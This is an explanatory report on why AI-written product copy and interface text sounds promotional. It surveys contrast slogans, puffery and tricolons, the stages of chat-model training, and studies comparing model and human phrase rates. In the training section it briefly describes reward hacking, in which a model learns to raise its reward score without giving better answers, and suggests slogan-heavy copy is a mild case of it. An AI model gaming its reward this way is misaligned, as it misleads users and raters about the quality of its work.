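# Why AI-written product copy and interface text sounds promotional

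## The phrases in question and how chat models are trained

Chat models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that write text in response to typed requests. People use them for product copy, such as headlines and product descriptions, and for interface text, the short wording inside a website or app, such as button labels, error messages, onboarding lines and the text on empty screens. The results often read like advertising, even when the user asks for something plain. Three invented pairs of examples show the difference between promotional and plain wording.

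| Where the text appears | Plain version | Inflated version |
|---|---|---|
| Product page | A shared calendar for teams of up to 50 people. It syncs with Outlook and Google Calendar. | Built for teams that never stand still. This isn't just a calendar. It's a new era of working together: clear, connected and effortless. |
| Empty screen | No invoices yet. Create an invoice. | Every great business begins with a single invoice. No clutter, no chaos, just possibility. |
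| Error message | Your file didn't save because your storage is full. Delete some files and try again. | This is a pause, not a setback. Your ideas deserve room to grow, and your storage is ready for its next chapter. |

The inflated versions are longer but leave out useful information. The calendar description omits the limit of 50 people and the names of the two services the calendar works with. The inflated error message doesn't tell readers whether the file saved.

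### The patterns and their names

The largest change is the grand claim of significance. A calendar is described as an era, and an invoice as the origin of a great business. Lawyers call the commercial version puffery, meaning general praise that nobody can check and no reasonable buyer relies on. *Signs of AI writing* gives real examples from chat models. It is an advice page by WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of Wikipedia editors who look for undisclosed machine-written text. One article described the founding of Catalonia's statistical institute as "marking a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain". The editors report that chat models slip into the tone of an advertisement or travel guide even when the prompt asks for encyclopedic prose. They also describe the loss of detail seen in the calendar example, and illustrate it with the "inventor of the first train-coupling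 device" turning into "a revolutionary titan of industry".

A contrast construction sets aside one description to assert another. The calendar copy has "not just X, it's Y", the empty screen has "no A, no B, just C", and the error message has "X, not Y". "X rather than Y" is another form. The construction has no settled name. Oremus (2026), in *The Most Famous AI Writing Tic Is Also the Most Mysterious*, reports that a product manager at OpenAI calls it "contrastive phrasing" and that the most popular label is "negative parallelism". Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, prefers "epanorthosis", the Greek rhetorical term for self-correction, and gives the example "We do not sell products. We build experiences." In that slogan, as in many others, Y is a grander word than X, so the contrast also implies significance.

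Inverted phrasing reverses the order a reader expects. "Built for teams that never stand still" puts the description before the thing it describes. A Wikipedia article on an Ethiopian town began the same way, with "Nestled within the breathtaking region of Gonder". A contrast that puts the denial first is also inverted, because the reader learns what something isn't before learning what it is. "A pause, not a setback" has the ordinary order because the denial comes second. Researchers can swap the two halves of a sentence to see which order a rater prefers.

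The calendar copy's "clear, connected and effortless" is a group of three, classically called a tricolon. In *Why ChatGPT writes like that*, the linguist Colin Gorrie says that a chat model will rarely call something efficient without adding that it is also reliable and effective. Clipped fragments are partial sentences that stand alone for emphasis, as in "No clutter, no chaos, just possibility". Boggia lists an even shorter form, "X? No. Y."

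In the last pattern, an abstract noun does something only a person can do, as when ideas "deserve" room or storage is "ready" for a chapter. In a Wikipedia article about a Cadillac concept car, the design "communicates a powerful emotional presence". A milder, related pattern is avoiding the word "is". In another of the editors' examples, a gallery "serves as" an exhibition space.

### Why one such sentence proves nothing

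People invented all of these devices. Oremus points to *Julius Caesar* ("The fault, dear Brutus, is not in our stars, but in ourselves") and to 1990s commercials for a frozen pizza ("It's not delivery. It's DiGiorno."). Gorrie adds Kennedy's "Ask not what your country can do for you" and, for groups of three, Caesar's "Veni, vidi, vici". A single contrast is therefore almost no evidence of who wrote a text. Boggia treats three or more in a short passage as a strong but never conclusive sign of machine writing, and Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup gives a similar warning about its whole list, because the models were trained on human writing.

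In this report, a stylistic tic is a word or phrase that a model uses far more often than people do, or uses where the context doesn't call for it. The excess is large for some phrases and varies by model. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tends to use corrective wording such as "rather than", while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 tends to use superlatives such as "single most", and that the mix changes from one version to the next.

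Misplaced use is harder to define than frequency, and the clearest account of it comes from work on Mandarin. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied the Chinese equivalent of "not X, but Y". For each use, they asked whether the context had made X a real possibility and whether rejecting X told the reader anything new. Their example is a diagnosis of a slow computer, "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O", which is true and grammatical in all three of the cases they distinguish. If the user has just reported that a faster processor didn't help, the contrast is needed. If nobody has mentioned the processor, the contrast is unlicensed, meaning that the writer has raised an idea only to reject it. If the answer has already ruled the processor out, the contrast is redundant.

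The pizza slogan passes this test fairly well, since home delivery is an obvious alternative for someone who wants pizza. "This isn't just a calendar" does worse, because no visitor had suggested it was. Huxiu's *AI 满篇的“不是……而是……”，我开始不敢写了* (2026), a Chinese essay on the same construction, imagines a comic case in which a user asks how many minutes to boil an egg. The chatbot replies that boiling an egg is not waiting for food to get hot but the precise management of time and temperature.

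A headline on a sales page is supposed to sell, so a little puffery there may be what the client wants, but interface text has a different purpose. *Designing delightful frontends with GPT-5.4* (Fioca, Gillespie and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's guide to building websites with that model, includes instructions to prefer "utility copy over marketing copy" in dashboards and working tools, with headings such as "Plan status" and "Last sync". It also includes an instruction to rewrite any sentence that could appear in an advertisement until it sounds like part of the product. Anthropic's *frontend-design skill*, a file of instructions for its Claude models, similarly calls for plain descriptions instead of selling, and for error messages that explain what went wrong and how to fix it. It describes errors and empty screens as moments "for direction, not mood", a contrast construction that is justified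 because inflated versions of such text do supply mood. Both companies probably wrote these instructions because their models tend to write promotional copy.

### How developers train a chat model

Developers build a chat model in stages, and the promotional style could enter at almost any of them.

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer gathers a large body of text, much of it from the web, and trains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, training minimizes the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). This measure does not depend on whether the prose is good or fits its purpose, so a token from a sales page counts as much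 as a token from a court judgment. The result is a base model, which has not been trained as an assistant but continues the text it is given, so it will tend to complete a half-written product page.

Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, trains the base model to answer requests. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out which texts a model has trained on, describes the method as next-token prediction on pairs of prompts and responses, so only the training text differs from the previous stage. People may write the example responses, or the developer may take them from another chat model. In the second case, the new model imitates the older one's style as well as its answers.

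Next the developer collects preference data, which consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt with the better one marked. The choice may be made by a person or by an LLM judge, a language model that compares answers. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, describes how the developer then trains a reward model on thousands of these comparisons. The reward model is a separate network that learns to predict the raters' preferences by giving each answer a score. In the usual formula, if answers A and B have scores a and b, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. In this basic form, the training data record which answer won but not why. If the winning answers tend to be more accurate and also contain more slogans, the reward model may give higher scores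 for both.

Preference optimization uses these judgments to change the chat model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. A constraint keeps the model from changing so much that its language breaks down. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the pairs, without a reward model, and raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

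Many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In this stage, a fixed rule replaces the reward model. For example, a program checks the answer to a sum and rewards the model only if the answer is right. A rule can also check that a headline has fewer than eight words, but not whether it is overblown, so this stage has no obvious way to reward the promotional style directly, though it could have side effects.

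The order of the training stages varies. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) goes from instruction tuning to the reward model and then to reinforcement learning. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, leaves the reward-model stage until last. The stated reason is that a learned score is especially open to reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without giving better answers, and starting that stage late leaves less time for this to happen. If raters like slogans for their sound alone, a model that fills its copy with them is a mild case of reward hacking.

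Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a model released with checkpoints from pre-training, SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning and two intermediate stages. Anyone can give each copy the same prompt and count the phrases to look for the stage where a habit first appears. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish a comparable series for their leading chat models, so most direct evidence about what happens at each stage comes from smaller, open models.

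### Four explanations and what they predict

The simplest explanation is that models imitate the large amount of advertising and other promotional web text in their training data. If so, the habit should already be present in the base model, and it should be strongest when the prompt looks commercial, since a base model continuing a court judgment is unlikely to write like a sales page.

The reward explanation is that raters and reward models favor emphatic, polished phrasing, and that preference optimization then makes such phrasing more common. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of contrast in research papers on language technology, provides some direct support for the premise: it found that raters of preference data reward "rather than". If the explanation is right, a base model should use such phrasing at close to the human rate, and the rate should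 jump at RLHF or DPO. A rise at SFT would be harder to interpret, because it could reflect the tastes of whoever chose the example answers or imitation of a chat model that already used such phrasing.

A third explanation is that models write one token at a time, which makes "not just" a safer continuation of "This is" than any particular description, and that AI-written text reinforces the pattern when it is reused as training data. If so, base models of any age should already overuse the contrast construction, because they all write this way. The reuse of AI-written text should also make the habit stronger in base models trained on web text from after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 than in earlier ones. Boggia doubts that left-to-right writing could be the root cause and thinks it amplifies dispositions acquired in training.

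Finally, some people suspect that the phrases are a watermark, a statistical pattern that companies add on purpose so that a detector with the right key can identify the text. If so, the habit should begin abruptly at the step where the company adds the pattern, most likely while the finished model is generating text. Open checkpoints that researchers run on their own machines without watermarking software should not show the habit at all, unless the developer trained the pattern into the model or the model picked it up from watermarked text.

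## How often models use these phrases compared with people

All four explanations depend on models using promotional phrasing more than people do. The counts mostly confirm that they do, but the difference varies by phrase, model and model version. Nearly all the counts come from articles, research papers and chat answers, and no study described here sampled product descriptions or interface text separately. The closest evidence comes from corporate announcements and a broad sample of web pages.

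### How researchers measure a rate

A computer can easily count contrasts that use "rather than", because the two words almost always mark one. Contrasts of the form "X, not Y" are harder to count, because a comma followed by "not" also occurs in sentences that contrast nothing. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of language-technology papers, used a language model to judge 50 random matches for each pattern in papers from 2019 and from 2026. Every match for "rather than" was a genuine contrast. For "X, not Y", 38% were genuine in the 2019 papers and 94% in the 2026 papers. The raw count for "X, not Y" rose about fourfold, from 0.049 to 0.201 per 1,000 words, but multiplying each year's count by its share of genuine matches gives a rise of about tenfold. The searches also miss some real examples, and the researchers didn't estimate how many.

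Dividing the number of matches by the number of words makes long and short texts comparable, but a handful of product descriptions is too little text to show a difference between models and people. GPT-6 Sol, one of OpenAI's models, used "rather than" about twice per 1,000 words when it wrote research papers. At that rate, only about one in thirteen 40-word product descriptions would contain the phrase, and a button label almost never would.

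Many studies then divide the model's rate by the human rate. This ratio can be very large for a phrase that people hardly ever write. If people use a phrase once in a million words and a model uses it 82 times as often, the phrase still appears only about once in every 12,000 words of the model's text.

The human baseline should come from before ChatGPT, because later text may be partly machine-written and people have started to pick up the models' vocabulary. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analyzed 737,083 hours of podcast conversation, screened for unscripted speech. Words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common after its release. In the study's experiment with 496 people, a brief chat with a bot led participants to adopt its words. A baseline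 from 2026 would therefore understate the difference between models and people. An old baseline would include some unrelated changes in English over the intervening years.

Human and machine texts should also cover the same topics, or the study will count differences of subject as differences of style. Genre matters too, as Dolan (2026), in *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history*, reports early signs that models overuse the self-correcting contrast in some genres and underuse it in others. Researchers often match topics by giving a model the title or summary of a human text and asking for a new version, but the prompt itself can introduce error. In The Economist's *How to spot AI writing* (2026), journalists compared their own articles with versions that models wrote from AI-generated summaries, so some of the machine style may have come from the summaries.

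### Articles on the same topics

The largest comparison, by Druck, sets 10,000 human articles from before ChatGPT against 90,000 articles on the same topics, 10,000 from each of nine models. Every model received one fixed prompt, with no instruction to imitate human writers or avoid known habits (Franzen, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*). Druck counted a word, phrase or sentence pattern as a "tell" if a model used it at least twice as often as the human writers did, and found nearly 13,000 tells besides the em dash. About 65% of them occurred in only one company's models.

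| Model | Em dashes | A characteristic excess | Score for mannered prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 88% below the human rate | Corrective framing, such as "rather than" and "not just": about 12 times the human rate | 1.2 times the human score |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Close to the human rate | "Less X, more Y" comparisons: 82 times | About 2.5 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Far below the human rate | Intensifiers, such as "absolutely" and "highly": 13 times | About 2.5 times |

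The excesses in the third column can't be used to rank the models because they cover different kinds of phrases. Claude's 82 is for a narrow pattern that people seldom write. OpenAI's 12 covers a group of expressions, including "does not", which appears in many sentences that draw no contrast. The pattern Astra overuses is the closest of the three to the slogan "This isn't just a calendar". Astra also has the fewest em dashes relative to people, so someone who checked only for dashes would think its writing unusually human.

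Graphite, the search marketing company that published the study, helps clients' pages appear in search results and chatbot answers, and its business benefits from attention to AI writing. It has also released the articles and counts, so others can check them.

The Economist studied a smaller sample, 1.2 million words of its own articles and versions written by ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. To avoid mistaking its house style for human style in general, it also compared the machine text with journalism from three American news organizations and novels published between 1950 and 2022. Only Claude used more em dashes than human writers, and ChatGPT used markedly fewer. The machine texts had longer sentences with fewer commas and semicolons, and the most overused word was "and". They also contained more words with Latin endings, which the article links to George Orwell's complaint about pretentious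 diction. Graphite's result for Claude was slightly different, with Opus 5 using em dashes at close to the human rate. The two studies compared Claude with different human writers, and perhaps tested different versions of it.

Models from different companies write differently, even on the same topic. Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes linguist Karolina Rudnicka's comparison of texts about diabetes. ChatGPT wrote more formally and used the term "glucose", while Gemini tended to use more accessible language.

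### Ideas and objects with human verbs

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) measured how often models write sentences in which an abstract noun does something only a person can do. In one conversation, for example, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote, "A song doesn't ask you to turn melancholy into a calendar item." No fixed string of words identifies this pattern, so they used a grammar parser to find active verbs with inanimate subjects, then an automatic classifier to pick out the verbs that normally need a living subject. They studied casual conversations, coding sessions and essays by 14 models, though not every model did all three. All nine of the most advanced models used the pattern more than people did.

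The human comparison is good for essays, where it uses 2,934 highly graded essays by American school students on the same assignments. For chat, it uses film and television subtitles, which are only a rough substitute.

Clark and colleagues also made a second baseline by translating each machine-written sentence into Japanese and back. This keeps the meaning but changes the wording, so if a feature becomes rarer, the model had another way to express the same content. Verbs for human actions with inanimate subjects became rarer for most of the advanced models. Translation tends to flatten any distinctive prose, which could explain part of the drop, but the smaller Llama models' text changed much less when translated the same way. They chose these features because earlier experiments had linked them to harder reading. Hard-to-read text is a larger problem in an error message than in a headline,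 since someone reading an error message is usually trying to fix something.

### "Rather than" in research papers

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* has the clearest before-and-after count of a single phrase. "Rather than" occurred 0.134 times per 1,000 words in 4,744 papers from 2019 and 0.993 times per 1,000 words in 1,821 papers from 2026, about a sevenfold increase. The share of papers that used it at least once rose from 36% to 94%.

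Other ways of expressing the same contrast became rarer. "Instead of" fell from 0.165 to 0.105 per 1,000 words, and "as opposed to" also fell. "Not only X but Y", which is closer to sales language, rose modestly from 0.079 to 0.119. The growth is concentrated in "rather than" and "X, not Y", so a greater need for contrasts in the subject matter probably doesn't explain it.

Nobody knows how much of each 2026 paper a model wrote, so the researchers gave models the titles and abstracts of real papers and had them write the rest. In the 200 originals from 2019, "rather than" occurred 0.11 times per 1,000 words, compared with 1.62 times in GPT-5.6 Sol's versions and 1.98 times in GPT-6 Sol's. Both models used it in every paper. In a smaller run with 45 of the same source papers, three Claude models used it between 0.72 and 0.89 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.07 in the originals.

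GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, used the phrase only 0.08 times per 1,000 words, about as often as the human authors. Its papers were less than a quarter of the requested length, so the comparison is imperfect, but not every chat model uses the phrase heavily. These rates may not apply to product copy, which seldom has to compare methods the way research papers often do.

### Contrasts that the context doesn't call for

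A high rate could be harmless if each contrast told the reader something useful. Peng and colleagues tested this for the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", starting with its frequency in 5,285 answers by five commercial models to Chinese prompts. Relative to text length, GLM used the construction 2.5 times as often as the human writers, Gemini 3.6 times, GPT 4.9 times, Qwen 7.2 times and DeepSeek 9.2 times. These ratios are approximate because the human texts contained only 38 occurrences and answered different prompts. The search also accepted more forms of the construction in the human texts than in the models' answers, so the real gap is probably larger.

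The researchers built a decision tree, a fixed sequence of questions, to judge whether each use was needed. The first three questions are about faults, and a use counts as defective if the answer to any of them is yes.

1. Does the sentence conflict with the facts or contradict itself?
2. Does it attribute to someone a view that they didn't hold?
3. Does the rejection of X confuse or mislead the reader in some specific way?

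If a use has no such fault, three more questions apply. If the answer to any of them is no, the use is optional, meaning correct but unneeded.

4. Can the reader recognize X as the rejected idea and Y as its replacement?
5. Does anything in the context, apart from the contrast itself, give a reason to reject X?
6. Does the rejection settle something that was still open?

A use that passes all six questions is substantive. According to one model's commentary, Lionel Messi's World Cup title came "not because he finally won" but because he had given more than twenty years for this complete redemption. The sentence passes the first three questions because it has no established factual error, attributes no view to anyone and isn't confusing. It passes the fourth because it rejects one explanation of the title and offers another. It fails the fifth because nobody had reduced the title to merely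 winning before the sentence introduced the idea.

A swimmer's victory speech in the same collection uses the same form, but there it is acceptable. The swimmer recalls not the moment of touching the wall but every morning of the past few years. A new champion would naturally think of the finish, and a long history of injury gives this one a reason to think of the years of training instead.

Of the 307 model uses that Peng and colleagues classified, 45.9% were substantive, 52.8% optional and 1.3% defective. Of 33 human uses, 63.6% were substantive and 33.3% optional. Models seem to produce more contrasts than people do, and a larger share of them seem to be optional. The evidence for the first finding is much stronger, because with only 33 human uses, the true optional share could plausibly be from about 20% to 50%. Language models assigned the labels. A different model labeled the human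 texts, and its labels did not receive the later review that the others did. When two people with linguistics training independently labeled 100 cases, they agreed on the main category in 77.

Redundant contrasts, in which the answer had already covered X, made up 28.0% of the model uses. Half of them came in the last 14% of the answer, often near a phrase that introduced a summary. Product copy rarely has a summary, so unlicensed contrasts, in which nothing had raised X, are more relevant to a headline or an empty screen. These made up 24.1% of uses by models and 12.1% of uses by people.

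For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, two of the researchers labeled 1,000 uses of "rather than" as annoying or legitimate without knowing which papers they came from. One found 11.5% of the 2026 uses annoying, compared with 1.6% of the 2019 uses. The other found 8.3% annoying, compared with none from 2019. They seldom objected to the same sentences, and both had expected the newer papers to annoy them more. The phrase appears eight times in the average 2026 paper, so they estimate that about half of these papers contain at least one use that annoys a given reader.

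### Which habits faded and which grew

"Delve" was the early symbol of machine writing. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), Kobak and colleagues searched more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and found a sharp rise in the use of hundreds of style words in 2023 and 2024. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* describes a later study of preprints, in which Geng and Trotta found that some words associated with ChatGPT had begun to decline while others kept rising.

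The models also changed. Druck tracked 11 well-known signs of AI writing, including "delve" and "landscape", and found that their average strength fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the company. GPT-6 Astra now uses such words 29% less often than the human writers did.

The em dash took longer to fade from OpenAI's models. McGill University cites an independent researcher's finding that GPT-4.1 used it 3.28 times as often as people do in essays. In late 2025, RTÉ described a Washington Post study of ChatGPT's messages in which the dash was still becoming more common, as was "not just X, but Y". By the following autumn, the dash had almost disappeared from OpenAI's newest model, and corrective phrasing was 12 times as common as in human writing.

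The table below combines those results with Franzen's figure for Opus 5.5 and the rates from machine-written research papers. The remaining comparisons are from Druck.

| Habit | Earlier model | Later model | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dash, OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 3.28 times the human rate in essays | GPT-6 Astra: 88% below the human rate in articles | Faded |
| Em dash, Anthropic | Claude Opus 5: close to the human rate | Claude Opus 5.5: 99% lower | Faded |
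| "In addition", OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 14 times Astra's rate | GPT-6 Astra | Faded |
| "Need not", OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra: 17 times Sol's rate | Grew |
| "Rather than" in research papers, OpenAI | GPT-4o: 0.08 per 1,000 words | GPT-6 Sol: 1.98 per 1,000 words | Grew |
| "X, not Y" in research papers, OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.22 per 1,000 words | GPT-6 Sol: 1.23 per 1,000 words | Grew |
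| Mannered prose, Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 5: score 19% higher | Grew |

The habits that faded include the ones readers joked about most, which suggests that developers work on the complaints they hear. But the total number of tells has not clearly fallen. Druck found about 3,700 in Astra's articles, slightly more than in GPT-5.6 Sol's, and the two models shared only 45% of all the tells found. Astra's overall word choice is also further from human writing than that of the much older GPT-4.1.

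Anthropic's latest change, by contrast, brought the model's overall word use closer to that of the human articles. Franzen reports that the divergence fell from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5. Clark and colleagues independently found that Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons of features linked to difficult reading. However, Opus 5.5 still had 2,548 tells.

### Company announcements and the web

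Corporate announcements are closer to product copy than research papers are. Barron's searched press releases, regulatory filings and transcripts of analyst calls from large American companies for "it's not just X, it's Y". Barron's found the phrase in about 46 documents in 2022, according to The Decoder, and in 49 in 2023, 100 in 2024 and 208 in 2025, according to *Your shareholder letter sounds like ChatGPT wrote it* (Liebergall, 2026). These counts aren't adjusted for how many documents the companies published or how long they were, so they can't be compared with a rate per 1,000 words.

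Counting these phrases doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote them. Citizens Financial Group told shareholders, "Our ship is not just on the horizon—it is coming in", and confirmed that its communications team uses AI assistance. The search also found wording from Schwab, which said a person had written it.

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* draws on about 490,000 English-language pages from a public web archive. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, the "not just X, it's Y" pattern rose from 0.87 to 2.36 uses per 10,000 words between early 2023 and early 2026. The rate nearly tripled, but it was still only about one use per 4,200 words.

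Dash use on the web differs from dash use in the newest models. On the web, it rose from 5.79 to 11.19 per 10,000 words over the same period, mostly since the start of 2025. Brewster (2026) found the same trend in 1,276 essays from the newsletter platform Substack, where the average rose from about one dash per 1,000 words before ChatGPT to nearly five in 2026. Published text includes the output of older models and writing by people who have picked up their habits, so it is a poor guide to what a current model will write.

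Pew Research Center also ran an AI detector on the pages. In early 2026, the detector flagged 9.4% of .com pages, about twice the share on .org and roughly ten times the share on .edu and .gov. The detector makes mistakes on individual pages, and .com includes news sites and personal blogs as well as shops.

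## The view that models learned the style from advertising and web copy

Chat models may write promotional copy because they learn in pre-training to continue text from the web, much of which people wrote to sell something. When a user asks for a headline for a calendar app, the closest match in the training data is probably the top of a sales page. On this view, the model's headlines sound like advertising because it has learned the genre correctly, as it has with contracts.

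Nobody seems to know how much of the training data is promotional. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), which studied the websites that supply AI training data, comes closest to an answer. In a random sample of web domains, 97% were personal or organizational websites, blogs or online shops. Among the largest sources, however, 72.9% were news sites, social media, forums or encyclopedias, and a large site contributes far more text than a small one. The categories are also broad, since an organization's website may belong to a software company or a church. Boggia thinks that copywriting, motivational posts and landing pages (the pages where a company first presents a product) make up a substantial fraction of web text, but calls their influence plausible but unmeasured.

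### How a prompt sets the genre

Advertising doesn't have to be a large share of the data to shape a headline. A model predicts each word from the words before it, and those words usually show what kind of text is under way. In simplified form, the prediction is a weighted average over genres:

P(next word | prompt) = Σ P(genre | prompt) × P(next word | genre, prompt)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that copywriters use a contrast slogan 20 times per 10,000 words and everyone else uses one twice. If a model responds to a vague prompt by giving promotional text a weight of 10%, it will use such slogans 3.8 times per 10,000 words. If the prompt is "Headline for a calendar app" and the weight rises to 90%, the rate becomes 18.2, nearly five times as high, even though the model is only imitating people.

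Training on web copy could lead models to write interface text like advertising. Web crawlers collect public pages, but most people see an empty invoice screen or a storage warning only after they log in. The training data therefore probably contain many more pages advertising invoicing software than examples of its empty screens, though this is a guess. A prompt that names the product and its customers may look like the start of an advertisement, and the model may answer with "Every great business begins with a single invoice." Models are also trained on software code, which contains many plain error messages, so a request that looks like code might produce plainer text.

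### Contrast slogans before chatbots

Advertisers used slogans built on a contrast for decades before chatbots existed. British advertisements in the 1960s described Treets as chocolates that "melt in your mouth, not in your hand". In the same decade, Oremus notes, the American football coach Vince Lombardi made famous the motto "winning isn't everything; it's the only thing".

By the early 1970s, marketing strategists were recommending contrast. Ries and Trout (1972), in *The Positioning Era Cometh*, advised companies with a truly new product to "tell the prospect what the product is not, rather than what it is". They argued that buyers mentally rank familiar brands and have no place for a new product until someone relates it to an old one. People called the first car a "horseless" carriage for this reason, and later examples include "tubeless" tires and "lead-free" gasoline. Seven-Up called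 its drink the "Un-Cola", and Ries and Trout report that sales rose by about 10% in the first year. These contrasts would probably pass the test that Peng and colleagues devised for Mandarin, because buyers already had the carriage or the cola in mind.

The form that people now associate with chatbots appeared soon afterwards. Phillips and Plexico, two US Navy officers who worked in marketing and public affairs, date the recruiting slogan "It's not just a job, it's an adventure" to 1976. It has the same structure as "This isn't just a calendar. It's a new era of working together", and both move from an ordinary noun to a grand one. The television channel HBO launched "It's Not TV. It's HBO." in 1996 with a $60 million campaign, according to Marketing Campaign Case Studies' *Overview of the It's Not T.V. It's HBO Campaign* (2011). The DiGiorno pizza slogan dates from the same decade. Chinese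 advertising also uses the construction. Huxiu gives examples such as a company that sells not coffee but a way of life, and a watch that is not just a watch but a health companion.

Because these slogans are famous, it is easy to overestimate how common the form was. In *Greatest Copy Shot Ever Written*, an article for A List Apart, the copywriter Nick Padmore classified the rhetorical devices in 115 slogans. Leading figures in advertising had nominated them in 2000 as the best of the twentieth century. Alliteration, metaphor and rhyme each occurred 15 times, parallelism 10 times, and personification 8 times. Exaggeration and lists of three occurred only twice each. Padmore had no category for contrast, but of the 19 five-word slogans in the article, only The Mail on Sunday's "A newspaper, not a snoozepaper" clearly has that form.

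The usual chatbot tagline doesn't much resemble the best human slogans, which have more rhyme and wordplay and fewer grand claims. Those slogans averaged 5.3 words, which leaves little room for a list of three. If models did learn from advertising, they probably learned more from the body text of ordinary company websites, which lists of favorite slogans don't include.

### Why models would use the pattern more than people do

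Given this history, models probably learned the pattern from their training data, but that doesn't explain why they would use it more often than people do. Pre-training pushes a model's probabilities toward the frequencies in its data. A model that fitted the data perfectly and sampled its words from those probabilities would use contrast slogans at the human rate for the genre. In the invented example, copywriters never exceed 20 per 10,000 words, so no prompt could raise such a model's rate above that, and a rate of 40 would need another cause.

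Many reports of overuse don't compare texts of the same genre. Oremus cites an estimate by Pangram, which makes an AI detector, that "not just X but Y" sentences are three times as common in AI writing as in human writing. In the invented example, genre alone produced a larger gap. A comparison of AI sales copy with human news articles would therefore find overuse even if the model imitated human sales copy perfectly. Druck and *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* avoid most of this problem by matching topic and type of text, and they still find large excesses.

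Shared web data also can't easily explain the differences those two studies found between models. Most of the tells in Druck's comparison belonged to only one company's models, although all the companies train on large amounts of web text. GPT-6 Sol overused "rather than", but the older GPT-4o didn't. Companies select and filter their data differently, which could account for some of this. But the web changes slowly, while Claude's em dashes nearly vanished from one version to the next. Boggia also cites Juzek and Ward, who investigated why models overuse words such as "delve" and found no evidence that training data were responsible.

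A defender of the imitation view could reply that "product copy" is too broad a category for comparison. A prompt for a "compelling landing page" may lead the model to imitate the most promotional startup websites, so its output could be more promotional than the average product page and still be an imitation of human writing. Training data also now includes AI-written text. Reuters Institute reports that a narrow majority of new articles on the web are AI-written, so a recent model could match its training data and still use promotional language more often than people do.

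A fair test would start a model on a human text and compare its continuation with what the person wrote next. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) does this with broad grammatical features that linguists use to distinguish types of writing. Because people's own style varies from one passage to the next, it divides the average difference between model and human by a measure of how much two consecutive human passages normally differ. Researchers could apply the same method to slogans by giving a base model the first half of a landing page from before ChatGPT, then counting the contrasts in the model's second half and in the original's. *LandingAgent* (2026), which describes a system for generating landing pages, includes a collection of 438 real ones, 82 of them for developer tools and infrastructure. Researchers could use these pages if they first removed any with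 AI-written text.

### Results by genre

Boggia compared human and model writing in seven genres. An eighth genre, promotional copy, had only model-written samples. The models were three sizes of Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus), and the prompts asked for short texts in each genre without mentioning rhetoric. Boggia's program counted "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and the two-sentence form "Not X. Y" in passages of a few hundred words. The rates below are per 10,000 words.

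| Genre | Human texts | Human rate | Claude rate | Claude compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | Wikipedia | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 times |
| Journalism | Wikinews | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 times |
| Research abstracts | Scientific preprints | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 times |
| Fiction | Arthur Conan Doyle | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 times |
| Informal questions and answers | Stack Exchange, before 2022 | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 times |
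| Argument | John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 times |
| Oratory | Speeches by Lincoln, Jefferson, Theodore Roosevelt and others | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 times |
| Promotional copy | None | Unknown | 26.4 | Unknown |

The Claude models clearly adjusted to the genre. They used the construction about 19 times as often in promotional copy as in encyclopedia entries, and apart from informal answers, they tended to use it more in genres where people also used it more. A model that had learned the habits of each genre would behave this way.

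In oratory, however, the models used the construction about twice as often as the human speakers, which imitation alone doesn't explain. The excess came from the two larger models, Sonnet with 37 uses per 10,000 words and Opus with 46, while Haiku matched the human rate with 15. The models used fewer neutral connecting words than the human speakers, so they weren't just adding more connectives of every kind.

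The statistical evidence is weak. Only the differences for oratory and informal answers were significant at the usual threshold, and neither would remain so after a strict correction for testing seven genres. The human speeches, essays and fiction are also a century or more old. Some of the difference in oratory could come from changes in public speaking, though Boggia suspects that older speeches, if anything, use more rhetoric.

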